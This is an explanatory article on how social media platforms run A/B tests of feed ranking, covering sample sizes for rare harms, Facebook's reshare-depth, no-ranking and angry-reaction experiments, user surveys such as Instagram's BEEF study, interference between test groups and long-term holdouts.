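An account usually stays in its randomly assigned group for the whole A/B test. With millions of people in each group, the groups are almost identical on average in age, politics and every other trait, including those the company never recorded. The ranking change therefore caused any difference in outcomes that is too large to be due to chance.

Tests usually cover whole weeks, because people use an app differently at weekends. A test of a few days can also be misleading if users press a new button only because it is new. Even a month-long test can miss effects that build up slowly or that spread from users with the new ranking to users without it.

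The test itself can affect people's lives. Eckles described a routine ranking experiment before the 2012 US presidential election, in which Facebook gave more than a million Americans a feed that favoured news from established outlets. A preliminary analysis concluded that this feed had increased their political knowledge, changed some of their policy preferences and raised turnout. A team testing a ranking change could influence an election without planning to, because a random sample of a national population includes many voters.

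The company also has to choose which outcomes count. Some platforms combine several metrics into one criterion instead of using guardrails, Eckles explained. According to an article on integrity work published by Progressive Hub, companies also judge every team's experiments on a shared set of metrics, which mostly measure growth and engagement.

A podcast test at Spotify, which Eckles also described, shows why the choice of metrics matters. Some users got recommendations based on their listening history, and others got recommendations based only on demographics such as age. The first group listened to somewhat more podcasts but from a narrower range of categories. A team responsible for listening time would launch the personalised version, but one responsible for helping people discover new subjects might not.

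### How many users a rare harm requires

Before the test, the team works out how many users it needs. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the change has no effect, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the standard formula for the number of users in each group:

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ² ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

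Here σ² is the variance, a measure of how much the outcome differs between users, and δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For an outcome that either happens to a user or doesn't, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of users it happens to. The formula becomes

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

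Suppose half of all users normally write a comment during the test, and one in 10,000 receives a threat of violence. The team wants to detect a 1% relative rise in commenters and a 10% relative rise in people threatened.

| | Writes a comment | Receives a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 50% | 1.0 per 10,000 |
| Rise to detect | to 50.5% | to 1.1 per 10,000 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.25 | about 0.0001 |
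| δ | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
| Users needed in each group | 160,000 | 16 million |

So the team needs a hundred times as many users to detect the threats, even though the relative rise is ten times larger. With the smaller groups, it should expect about 16 people threatened in the control group and 17 or 18 in the test group, and chance alone can easily produce a bigger gap. The test would have about a one-in-twenty chance of detecting the increase, hardly higher than its chance of a false alarm from a harmless change.

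On a platform with two billion users, that undetected increase would mean 20,000 more people threatened in each period as long as the test.

Halving the effect also quadruples the required sample, because n is inversely proportional to the square of δ (*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation*, 2024). Detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.05 per 10,000 would take about 64 million users in each group.

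A platform with two billion users can fill each group of 16 million with less than 1% of its users. It can't do so within a country where it has only five million users. Running the test for longer helps somewhat. If a second fortnight brings threats to a new set of people, both p and δ double and the required group size falls from 16 million to 8 million, but the people in the test are exposed for twice as long.

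The main danger of a small test is that someone will read "no significant rise" as "no rise". Suppose the groups of 160,000 produce 16 threats in the control group and 17 in the test group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about 60% to a rise of about 75%. A guardrail that blocks only statistically significant increases would let this change through, and the smaller the tests, the more harmful changes it would let through. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie below the agreed limit. The team would then have to enlarge the test or admit that it doesn't know whether the change stays within the limit.

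Teams can also survey users about what they saw, or count something more common that is related to the harm, such as views of inflammatory posts. Counting views requires far fewer users in the test, but the team then has to show that fewer views of such posts mean fewer threats.

### Three ways to slow a viral post

Facebook took this approach in the *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement from a team working on violence in society. The team wanted measures that Facebook could use in "at-risk countries" during periods of tension, when false rumours can lead to attacks. It tested three changes:

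- a "reshare speed limit", which slowed posts that were moving quickly from one person's reshare to the next;
- a demotion for posts at least two reshares away from the original;
- the removal of downstream MSI, the part of a post's score that predicts the interactions it will get as it is reshared onward.

None of these changes requires the software to understand a post. The team considered this an advantage because fact-checkers and automated classifiers covered many at-risk countries poorly. Facebook had already removed downstream MSI for posts about politics and health, but the classifier that recognised political posts missed many of them in those countries. The team also thought the changes would be easier to defend than judgements about individual posts.

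The experiment covered most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States, and was due to run for a month. Each change went to 1% of users, and another 1% formed the control group. The team planned to compare inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content", MSI and sessions.

In the comments, a colleague asked whether long reshare chains were also linked to harmful posts outside the United States, since the data shown came only from there. Another employee answered that Facebook had already used the reshare-depth demotion in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found it effective against inflammatory content, and that the experiment would provide "more robust data". An A/B test is useful here because when a company introduces a demotion during a crisis, inflammatory posts may decline because the crisis is ending. A control group goes through the same crisis without the demotion,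 so comparing the two groups helps separate the demotion's effect from the crisis's end.

In a country with ten million users, each group in this design would have only 100,000 people, enough to compare a common outcome but not rare violence. The team wanted to know which lever "or combination of levers" worked best, but three groups with one change each can't show directly what two changes do together. And if the team counted inflammatory posts with the same classifiers that covered these countries poorly, it would miss many of those posts in every group.

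The results don't appear to be public. The ranking documents that Cameron and colleagues published include the announcement but no report of what the experiment found.

They do include results from a related test in 2019, the Max Reshare Depth Experiment, which limited how many times people could pass a post along. Amnesty International's *Meta's Contribution to Human Rights Abuses in Northern Ethiopia* (2023) quotes the employee who ran it. The limit reduced several kinds of harm, including messages that called for violence. MSI fell, but other core measures of engagement were "unmoved".

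MSI was bound to fall, because it counted reshares and the change reduced them. The experiment failed by that metric, even though people used Facebook about as much as before and saw less harmful material. The employee wrote that Facebook might have to change how it defined MSI and set goals for it before such a limit could be adopted. The employee recommended the limit as an emergency measure and suggested that a weak form could be permanent.

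### Turning ranking off

In February 2018, a month after announcing the MSI change, Facebook ran a test with even more mixed results. A researcher asked, "What happens if we delete ranked News Feed?" and turned off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users, roughly a million people. The researcher left on the "integrity pass", an early stage of ranking that deals with harmful content. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the findings from a leaked internal document.

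| Metric | Change without ranking | How a team might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue from the feed | Rose | A success for the sales team |
| Time spent scrolling | Rose | More interest, or a longer search for something interesting |
| Posts hidden by users | Rose 50% | People disliked more of what they saw |
| MSI | Fell 20% | Fewer conversations, including fewer quarrels |
| Sessions | Were falling | People were starting to come back less often |
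| Measures of harmful content | Rose sharply | Ranking had been holding harmful posts back |

Most of these changes probably happened because people scrolled further to find posts they wanted and passed more advertisements. Posts from groups rose in the feed. People also saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on them. The researcher said Facebook normally demoted these posts heavily because users kept complaining about their quality.

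A company that judged the test only on revenue would have turned ranking off for everyone, but Facebook kept it. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* argued that this undercuts the claim that Facebook always chooses whatever makes the most money. It also acknowledged that annoyed users might eventually leave, which would reduce revenue. The falling sessions suggest that users had begun to leave, so keeping the ranked feed may also have been more profitable in the long run. The researcher wrote the report while the experiment was still running, so it doesn't show how far sessions would have fallen.

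The rise in harmful content is harder to interpret. It suggests that a simpler feed wasn't safer, at least for these users in these weeks. But they had built their lists of friends, groups and pages while ranking was hiding most of the posts they didn't want. The 2018 presentation "Is Ranking Good?" argued that ranking had reduced the downside of adding a friend "close to zero". Someone who has accepted 800 friend requests on that basis gets all 800 people's posts when ranking stops.

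*More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), by a former employee of an unnamed social media company, makes a similar objection to a test there, noting that ranking had also shaped what people posted. The February 2018 test is therefore good evidence of what would have happened if Facebook had suddenly switched ranking off, but much weaker evidence of what Facebook would have been like if it had never had ranking. Letting users in both groups clear out their friend lists before the test would have removed part of the difference, though everyone else would still have been writing posts for a ranked feed.

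## Measuring harm and value apart from engagement

Facebook's 2018 test without ranking raised ad revenue, and the evidence that users were getting worse feeds came mainly from counts of hidden posts and harmful content. Clicks, comments and time spent can't distinguish a post that people value from one they regret opening, so platforms also ask users about individual posts and bad experiences, pay people to rate posts, and train classifiers to recognise harmful ones.

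### Four measures and their errors

A post survey puts a question under a post, such as whether it was worth the reader's time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where staff from seven platforms and outside researchers discussed such measures. Five of the seven platforms already used post surveys. Each question interrupts the reader, so a platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of the posts people see.

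Much of the error in surveys comes from the wording. People rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, and asking whether a post was "worth your time" hardly separates good posts from very good ones, because both easily qualify. One YouTube survey tried to spread the answers out with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Post surveys are hard for outsiders to game because the platform picks the respondents at random. A campaign can send thousands of people to like a post, but it can't make the platform survey them. The company can manipulate the results more easily, because a team can try different wordings until the answers to an innocuous question support a demotion it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with misinformation.

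A survey of bad experiences asks people what happened to them over a period, usually the past week. It can pick up harm that no single post reveals, such as a stranger's private messages. But rare harms require large samples, and people misremember dates or disagree about what counts as bullying. Facebook's version, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), let people answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago", because they might otherwise report an older experience as if it had happened in the past week. Managers who have to hit a target on such a survey can improve the figure by narrowing or dropping a question, without making anyone safer.

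Platforms also pay raters to score posts against written guidelines, as Google does for search results. At 30 seconds per post, 100,000 ratings take more than 800 hours of paid work. Publishers who know the guidelines can imitate what raters look for, such as a named author and a list of sources, without checking their facts.

Raters typically err by missing context. Arturo Béjar led Facebook's safety engineering from 2009 to 2015, and his team built tools that asked teenagers what had upset them. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) reports that in half of the cases the teenagers flagged as most intense, the content looked benign to outsiders. For example, an ordinary group photo can be cruel to a classmate who understands why she isn't in it.

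A classifier learns from raters' labels and can then score every post at almost no cost. When the harm is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier wrongly flags many posts. Suppose 1% of comments are bullying, and a classifier flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 comments, it flags 80 that are bullying and 198 that aren't, so about 70% of the flagged comments aren't bullying.

Other errors come from how the company applies the result. According to an internal Facebook note from 2021, listed by Cameron and colleagues, some demotions were inaccurate partly because the system relied on web addresses. A demotion tied to a link also lowers posts by people who share the link to criticise it. Even a correct demotion may be too weak. Facebook could halve the score of a post it thought was bad, but Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at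 the top of people's feeds.

People evade classifiers by misspelling words or putting text inside a picture. Also, if the company demotes whatever a classifier flags and then measures harm with the same classifier, the measured harm will fall even if users now see more of the bad posts that the classifier misses. YouTube had the same problem with watch time.

### From a few thousand answers to every post

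In 2015 Facebook began using survey answers about individual viral posts to rank them. If most respondents said they would rather see another story than a viral hoax, Facebook would show the hoax lower in people's feeds, according to its post *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015). This works for posts with millions of viewers, but most posts have a few hundred at most. Nobody will ever answer a survey about those, so the platform has to predict what people would have said.

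Suppose a platform collects 5,000 yes-or-no answers to "Was this post worth your time?" For each answer, engineers record facts that they have for every post, such as whether a close friend wrote it and whether it drew more comments than likes. They set 1,000 answers aside and fit a model to the other 4,000. A simple model adds up points for each fact,

z = 0.4 + 0.8 (if a close friend wrote it) − 1.2 (if it has more comments than likes)

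and turns the total into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The fitting procedure chooses the three numbers, which are made up for this example, so that the probabilities match the 4,000 answers as closely as possible. A close friend's holiday photo with many likes has a total of 1.2, which gives a 77% chance of a yes. A stranger's post that started a quarrel has a total of −0.8, which gives a 31% chance. Engineers then test the model on the 1,000 answers not used for fitting. If it predicts those well enough, they add P(yes) to the ranking score with its own weight, alongside P(like) and P(comment).

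Real models use many more facts about the post and the viewer, but their predictions are still rough. One platform told the workshop that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If both followed a bell curve, an above-average prediction would be followed by an above-average answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That small advantage is nearly useless for judging one post, but it can still improve a feed because the feed applies it to thousands of posts.

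Facebook documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues describe a 15-day test in 2020 that added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to the ranking of political posts. This reduced views of misinformation by 12%, even though the survey hadn't asked about truth.

A prediction is also easier to game than the survey it is based on. The model above doesn't use the content of a post. It has only learned that quarrels tend to have more comments than likes, so a publisher could raise its score by asking followers to like everything. The model may also be much more accurate on posts about cats than on posts about politics, as several platforms found, and an average over all posts would hide that difference. Teams need to collect new survey answers for each kind of post they care about, and to keep doing so after launch.

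### The angry reaction

MSI's first formula counted every reaction emoji, including the angry face, as five likes. Before the launch, an employee asked colleagues whether this would make News Feed show more controversial posts than agreeable ones. A post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a post about one politician punching another would get angry faces and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible, and that the company was already working against engagement bait.

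Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji from five likes to four in 2018, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In April 2019, researchers began collecting evidence that politicians were exploiting anger. By November, they had found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news than on other posts about politics and health.

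The next month, a researcher pointed out a contradiction. Zuckerberg had told a user who wanted a dislike button to use the angry face, but at the time, an angry face counted four times as much as a like towards showing that user similar posts.

In January 2020, Facebook decided to lower the weight of all reactions but keep the weights equal. When a researcher asked why, a colleague answered that there were strong arguments on both sides and that the company was wary of judging the value of different emotions. Weighting them equally was also a judgement, since it treated a reader's fury and delight as equally good outcomes.

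That July, a report compared reactions to posts with viewers' opinions of them. The more "haha" reactions a political post had, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. "Haha" was also the most common reaction to political posts.

In September 2020 Facebook approved new weights of 2 for "love" and "care", 1 for "haha" and "wow", and 0 for "angry". According to Nieman Lab, company data scientists found that users then got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity was unaffected. Staff had debated the cut to "angry" for years as if it might reduce engagement.

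The published accounts don't include the size of these effects or the margin of error for the "unaffected" result. Facebook also changed several weights at once, so some of the improvement may be due to the new weights on "haha" and "wow". But the effects were in the direction the 2019 research predicted.

Facebook's staff also worked on prediction. Cameron and colleagues list a launch note titled "Using p(anger) to Reduce the Impact Angry Reactions Have on Ranking Levers", which they describe as an internal test. By analogy with P(like), p(anger) is probably the estimated probability that a viewer will react angrily.

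Some critics thought the press had exaggerated the story. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the coverage made it look as though Facebook had valued anger above happiness, even though every reaction had the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts.

Both points are correct, and they rule out the claim that Facebook set out to reward anger, but not the harm. Hearts mostly went to other posts, so their large total did little to offset the boost a political post got from hundreds of angry faces. The harm depended on which posts each reaction raised in the ranking, and among political and health posts, the angry face disproportionately raised the worst ones.

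Prompted by a former integrity worker, Platformer cautioned in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that reporters had been naive about the role of posts on Workplace, Facebook's internal message board. Colleagues had no particular duty to act on a question posted there, so the delay after November 2019, when there was a study, is harder to excuse than the launch.

Comments also received the same weight regardless of tone. By 2019 Facebook was asking users in 20 countries whether a comment they had just seen was high or low quality. Higher ratings were correlated with less bullying and more "love" reactions, and models that predicted the ratings reportedly worked well in languages other than English. Another internal note described a plan to stop counting engagement bait, bullying and excessive commenting towards the MSI metric. This would have affected every later A/B test, because until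 then a change that caused more bullying could score as an increase in meaningful interaction.

### What Instagram's users reported

Béjar returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, after his teenage daughter and her friends repeatedly received unwanted sexual advances on the app. He told the Japanese newsroom Tansa, in *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, that he first suggested setting goals based on the harm people experienced, but the goals disappeared when senior executives reviewed them. He concluded that he needed data, so he and his colleagues developed the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. Instagram ran a survey based on it from 27 June to 8 July 2021.

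Almost 240,000 users took part in the survey, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Instagram (2024) described the method in slides that later became a court exhibit. The survey covered 22 problems, and each person answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. In the past week, 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five. The share was 54.1% among people aged 13 to 15 and 31.2% among those aged 45 or over.

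The 22 problems included app crashes, too many advertisements and the feeling that too few people saw one's posts, so the 51.6% isn't a rate of serious harm. But nobody answered questions about all 22, so the share who had experienced at least one must have been higher than 51.6%.

The figures for single problems are more informative, but the first to circulate were wrong. On 5 October 2021, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg that 24.4% of 13-to-15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week. The researchers later revised this to 13%. Béjar (2023) explains in notes on the documents he gave the Senate, *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, that the percentages for each age group were calculated only among people who had reported some bad experience. Taking 24.4% of the 54.1% who had done so gives 13.2%, which matches the revision. The email's figures for being bullied (21.8%) and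 for feeling worse about oneself by comparison with others (39.4%) need the same correction, which would bring them to about 12% and 21%.

Even the corrected figures are far higher than prevalence, the measure Meta preferred to cite in public, would suggest. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to content breaking the company's rules, whereas the survey figures are shares of people.

Suppose 5 in every 10,000 views are of posts that break the rule against bullying, a prevalence of 0.05%, and a typical user views 300 posts a day. That is 2,100 views a week, including about one rule-breaking post on average. If such posts were scattered evenly, 65% of users would see at least one in a week. If they were concentrated so that each affected user saw ten, about 10% of users would see any. The prevalence is the same in both cases, so a company can't use it to tell which one it has.

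The survey and the prevalence measure also count different things. Béjar's daughter, then 16, posted about cars and got the comment "Get back to the kitchen." It upset her badly but was far from breaking any rule, so the survey would count it and prevalence would not. Béjar wrote to Zuckerberg that the company didn't know how much of the content that people experienced as harassment or racism broke its rules, and suggested it might be less than a tenth. Private messages widen the gap between the two measures. Among people who reported unwanted advances, 68.6% said they had come by direct message, and almost 94% said the sender was a stranger.

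User complaints also miss most bad experiences. Béjar estimated in his email that 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of those reported cases. At those rates, 2 out of every 10,000 people with a bad experience would see the content taken down.

Meta has questioned the survey's value. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports another result from the 2021 survey and quotes a deposition in which Adam Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the figure on nude images came from asking users about their experiences, not from reviewing posts.

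Mosseri's objection has some merit. People forget, exaggerate and interpret questions differently, and only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey, so the age figures leave out about a third of them. But Stone's distinction doesn't weaken the survey, because only the recipient can say whether an advance was unwanted.

The survey's design also dealt with part of Mosseri's objection. Instagram gave the survey to ordinary users and a holdout that hadn't received the well-being team's recent changes. If people exaggerate, they should do so about equally in both groups, so the difference between the groups is still meaningful. Ordinary users reported seeing fewer disturbing images and having less trouble posting, but also worrying more about their data. The slides report no other significant differences, though the sample was large enough to detect a gap of one percentage point.

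Béjar told the Senate that Zuckerberg never answered the email, while Mosseri asked for a meeting. In August 2026, Béjar testified in a trial against Meta in Oakland, California, that the company's culture had put user numbers ahead of child safety measures (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*).

### Broad questions and delayed effects

A company could also ask people whether they are satisfied with the product or happy in general, but the platforms at the workshop found that ranking changes rarely shift the answers enough to detect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had MSI with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on well-being. One platform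 said that "a narrow scope works" and that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but hard to make teenagers happier in general.

MSI also shows why even a survey needs a control group. In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. Yet in a holdout test that year, MSI raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. Feeds may have been getting worse for other reasons, with MSI slightly slowing the decline. Other large surveys found barely significant or insignificant effects on satisfaction, so MSI probably made little difference to reported satisfaction.

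Cunningham and colleagues conclude that demoting posts that score badly on quality measures, such as those for clickbait or misinformation, often raises long-run retention, meaning people's continued use of the platform. This is the workshop's most commercially important claim. Many participants had found that low-quality posts get more engagement, so demoting them should reduce engagement at first. Cunningham and colleagues cite two experiments that followed users for long enough to see a reversal.

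| | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Removed several quality terms from some users' ranking | Demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos |
| Early result | After a month, about 0.4% more posts viewed | After three weeks, 0.5% less watch time |
| Later result | After two years, less activity than other users | After three months, more watch time than the holdout |

From a launch test of one or two weeks, both companies would have concluded that higher quality reduces engagement. A team using sessions or watch time as its guardrail would have rejected the better feed.

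Two experiments are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and the sources don't give the size of either later result. YouTube's result was reported by its own engineer, Goodrow, and a company has little reason to publicise a quality measure that permanently lost it users. Several of the workshop paper's authors also worked at platforms, and no public data supports much of what participants reported at the workshop.

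Both experiments were also largely about clickbait, which disappoints the people who click on it. After enough of it, they may well stop opening the app. A false story that confirms its readers' political views doesn't disappoint them, so demoting it might permanently reduce engagement. The angry-reaction cut is mildly encouraging, since misinformation fell without any reported loss of activity, but nobody has published a long test of misinformation demotions alone. For post surveys, several platforms said that at least one of their prediction models correlated with long-term retention, but the paper cites no clear public evidence either way.

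## Effects that a short test on individual users cannot show

A longer test can reveal slow reversals like those Facebook and YouTube saw with clickbait. But when only a small random group gets the change, creators keep writing for the ranking that nearly everyone else has, and people in the test group affect people outside it, however long the test runs.

### Creators adapt after launch

Suppose half of all posts are negative, and a new ranking doubles the weight of negative posts, so that each gets twice as many views as a positive one. If q is the share of posts that are negative and w is the weight of a negative post relative to a positive one, then

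negative share of views = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

| Posts available | Old ranking (w = 1) | New ranking (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% negative | 50% | 67% |
| 80% negative | 80% | 89% |

An A/B test before launch compares the two figures in the top row and shows a rise of 17 percentage points. After launch, creators notice that negative posts do better and write more of them. If 80% of posts become negative, negative exposure reaches 89%, a total rise of 39 points, which is more than twice what the test measured. One Polish party reported that 80% of its own posts were negative after the MSI change.

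A holdout wouldn't reveal this either. Users in it keep the old ranking, but they read posts by the same creators as everyone else, so their negative exposure rises to 80%. The company would compare 89% with 80% and might conclude that the harm had halved since the test. Google's advertising experiments have the same limit. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) warns that randomising users can't measure how a change affects advertisers and publishers, or how they react to it.

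The easiest remedy is to measure what people post as well as what they see. Every week the company can draw a random sample of new posts, regardless of how many views they got, and have raters label them. A sample of 2,000 gives the share of negative posts to within about two percentage points. Rating it takes about 17 hours at 30 seconds per post, which is little enough work to repeat for every change in the ranking weights.

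An election might also raise the negative share. To separate its effect from that of the ranking change, the company needs a comparison group of creators whom the ranking change hardly affects. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) makes this kind of comparison to study how Facebook treated news. It compares reactions to news posts with 1.9 billion reactions to 396,468 posts by 21 other pages, such as Walmart's and the National Football League's. Subtracting the change on the other pages from the change on the news pages removes changes common to both, such as those caused by people using Facebook less. A company could do the same with the tone of posts by comparing publishers that get most of their readers from its feed with publishers that get few from it.

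Both methods work only after launch. To see how creators adapt before a full launch, the company has to let some of them experience the new rewards, which in practice means launching in one country or language for several months. That is expensive and hard to justify for a small adjustment, but the ordinary A/B test can show when it might be worthwhile. If one kind of post gains a lot of reach per post in the test, and creators could easily make more of it, they probably will. After launch, the warning sign is that the control group's feed gets worse along with everyone else's.

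### Users in one group affect the other

Before a launch, a company wants to know the full effect, which is the outcome if everybody has the new version minus the outcome if nobody does. An A/B test instead measures the difference between two groups who use the platform together. The bias from interference is the measured difference minus the full effect.

Suppose people write 10 comments a week under the old ranking, and the new ranking leads a user to write one more. A user whose friends all have the new ranking gets more replies and writes another comment a week in response, whichever ranking that user has.

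| Who has the new ranking | Test user writes | Control user writes | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 10 | |
| Half of users | 11.5 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Everybody | 12 | | |

The new ranking's full effect is two extra comments, but the test detects only one. Giving the new ranking to more users doesn't fix this, because their comments increase commenting equally in the test and control groups.

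Competition between creators produces the opposite error. Suppose a company promotes the videos of a randomly chosen half of its creators. Their views rise from 1,000 each to 1,200, while the other creators' views fall from 1,000 each to 800. The test shows a gain of 400 views per creator. But viewers watch no more than before, so promoting every creator would leave each with 1,000 views.

Interference between the groups can hide nearly all of a harmful effect. Suppose a new ranking makes people write more insults. If 1% of users get the new ranking and insults land at random, about 99% of the extra insults go to people who don't have it. A survey on whether users had been insulted would find no difference between the groups, however large the increase. The company can easily avoid this particular mistake by counting insults according to who wrote them.

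When an effect passes back and forth between people, engineers usually randomise by cluster. They divide users into clusters of people who mostly interact with one another, such as the residents of one town, and give everyone in a cluster the same version. If 80% of a user's interactions stay inside the cluster, the test in the example would measure 1.8 comments instead of 1.

This takes many more users, because people in a cluster resemble each other and the thousandth person adds less information than the first. The required sample grows by a factor of

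1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more than strangers to 1 for identical. With clusters of 1,000 and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. A test that needed 160,000 people in each group now needs almost 1.8 million.

Whole countries make the cleanest clusters because most of a person's friends, and most of the publishers they read, are in the same country. But there are few countries, and they differ in many ways. Suppose a platform tests a change in six countries and matches each to a similar country without the change. If the change had no effect, the test country would still do worse in all six pairs one time in 64 by chance. If it did worse in only five of the six, luck would be a reasonable explanation.

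A platform should consider using clusters to test changes to comments, messages, reshares or groups, but it doesn't need them to test the size of a font. It can first check whether interference is large by randomly assigning regions to give the change to either 1% or 20% of their users, then comparing the control groups. In the example, control users would write 10.01 comments in the 1% regions and 10.2 in the 20% regions. If the control groups don't differ, the platform can skip the larger test.

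### Habits that take months to change

Novelty wears off within days or weeks, but habit and fatigue can take much longer to show. People keep opening an app out of habit after it gets worse, or gradually tire of something they liked at first.

Google studied one such effect in search advertising. Users who keep seeing poor advertisements become less inclined to click on any, which Hohnhold and O'Brien call "ads blindness" in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015). Extra advertisements can therefore raise revenue in a short test and lower it later.

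Hohnhold and colleagues wanted to measure what users learn from seeing more advertisements. They showed one group more advertisements for about three months, then gave both groups the same advertisements again in a "post-period". Any difference in clicking that remained had to come from what users had learned. They found that they couldn't measure this learning from clicks during the first three months, because the direct effect of having more advertisements on the page shifts with the season and with other changes to the system, and even small shifts were larger than the learning.

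A post-period can measure users' learning only after the test ends. To track it during the test, the researchers picked a new random group each day from users who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw advertisements chosen in the same way, and differed only in what they had seen before.

Users' willingness to click changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level. In an invented example with this pattern, extra advertisements raise revenue by 6% at once, but users eventually click 10% less. About 27% of that decline happens within two weeks and 86% within 90 days.

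| Time since the change | Fall in clicking from learning | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | +6% |
| Two weeks | 2.7% | +3% |
| 90 days | 8.6% | −3% |
| Eventually | 10% | −5% |

A launch review after two weeks would approve the change. Google instead cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The researchers also built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures of advertisement quality, so that Google wouldn't need three months for every decision. They had few data points to fit it to, because each took about three months to collect, and they found changes to the page's design much harder to model. A feed team would have to run its own long tests before trusting such a model.

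One weakness is that Google tracked browser cookies rather than people, so users who deleted their cookies dropped out of the study. The researchers replied that the quality of the advertisements predicted the size of the effect, which would be odd if the effect came from some peculiarity of long-lived cookies.

Facebook found a similar reversal when it sent some users only a few notifications. Their use of Facebook fell at first, but Meta's analysts ran the experiment for a year. In the post quoted by *Analytics at Meta* (2023), they report that use slowly recovered and ended higher than with the usual number of notifications. The post doesn't give the size of either change.

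To find out whether notifications bring people back, a platform has to compare the total use of people who get them with that of a group that gets fewer. Clicks on the notifications are a poor substitute. At Instagram, Meta (2022) used a model to send a daily digest to the people most likely to click on it. The click rate rose, but many of those people were heavy users who would have seen the same stories without a reminder.

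*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, describes what may be the longest-running published holdout. Since 2013 Facebook has shown no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users, who don't know they are in a special group. By 2022, users who saw advertisements were spending 9.4% less time on Facebook than users in the holdout. The researchers also offered 53,166 users in 13 countries choices, with real money at stake, about giving up Facebook for a month. The typical price users required to give it up was $31.04 with advertisements and $31.95 without. The confidence interval for the effect of advertisements on this value runs from a $3.06 loss to a $1.25 gain, so the study rules out a large loss but not a modest one.

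A holdout of 0.5% of three billion people contains 15 million users, and Facebook earns no advertising revenue from them, so this holdout must be expensive. Most holdouts cost less, but engineers still have to maintain an old version, and the users in the holdout miss any improvement. If the change is a safety measure, as in one TikTok holdout, those users go without the protection.

It makes sense to run a test for months when a change gets its early gains from more advertisements, more notifications or more tempting headlines. It also makes sense when a team is about to drop an improvement because it lowers use in the first two weeks. The team can plot the effect for each week of the test. If the effect is still changing in the last week, the test ended too early.

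### Six countries with a separate feed for news

In October 2017 Facebook ran a test wide enough to show how publishers and their readers would respond. In Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka, it moved posts by Pages from the main feed to a second feed called Explore. The main feed kept posts from friends, including news they shared, and Pages could pay to have their posts appear there.

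Users had said they wanted to see more from friends and family. Mosseri said at the time that the goal was to find out whether people preferred "separate places for personal and public content", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Testing times for publishers on Facebook*. Facebook planned to look at whether users shared and commented more and whether they said they liked the change. Testing in whole countries was useful because a person's friends need the same feed before their conversations can change.

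Publishers noticed within days. The Slovak Spectator (2017) reported that posts from several major news sites were reaching two thirds fewer people. Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017) collected figures from Guatemala and Cambodia, and Šajkaš did so for Serbia in *Facebook's "Explore Feed" Experiment Threatens Independent Voices in Serbia*.

| Outlet | Country | Reported change |
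|---|---|---|
| Soy502 | Guatemala | Traffic down 66% |
| Nómada | Guatemala | Traffic down 57% |
| Plaza Pública | Guatemala | Visits from Facebook down 48% |
| Khmerload | Cambodia | Reach down by half |
| Pištaljka | Serbia | Reach down 85% |

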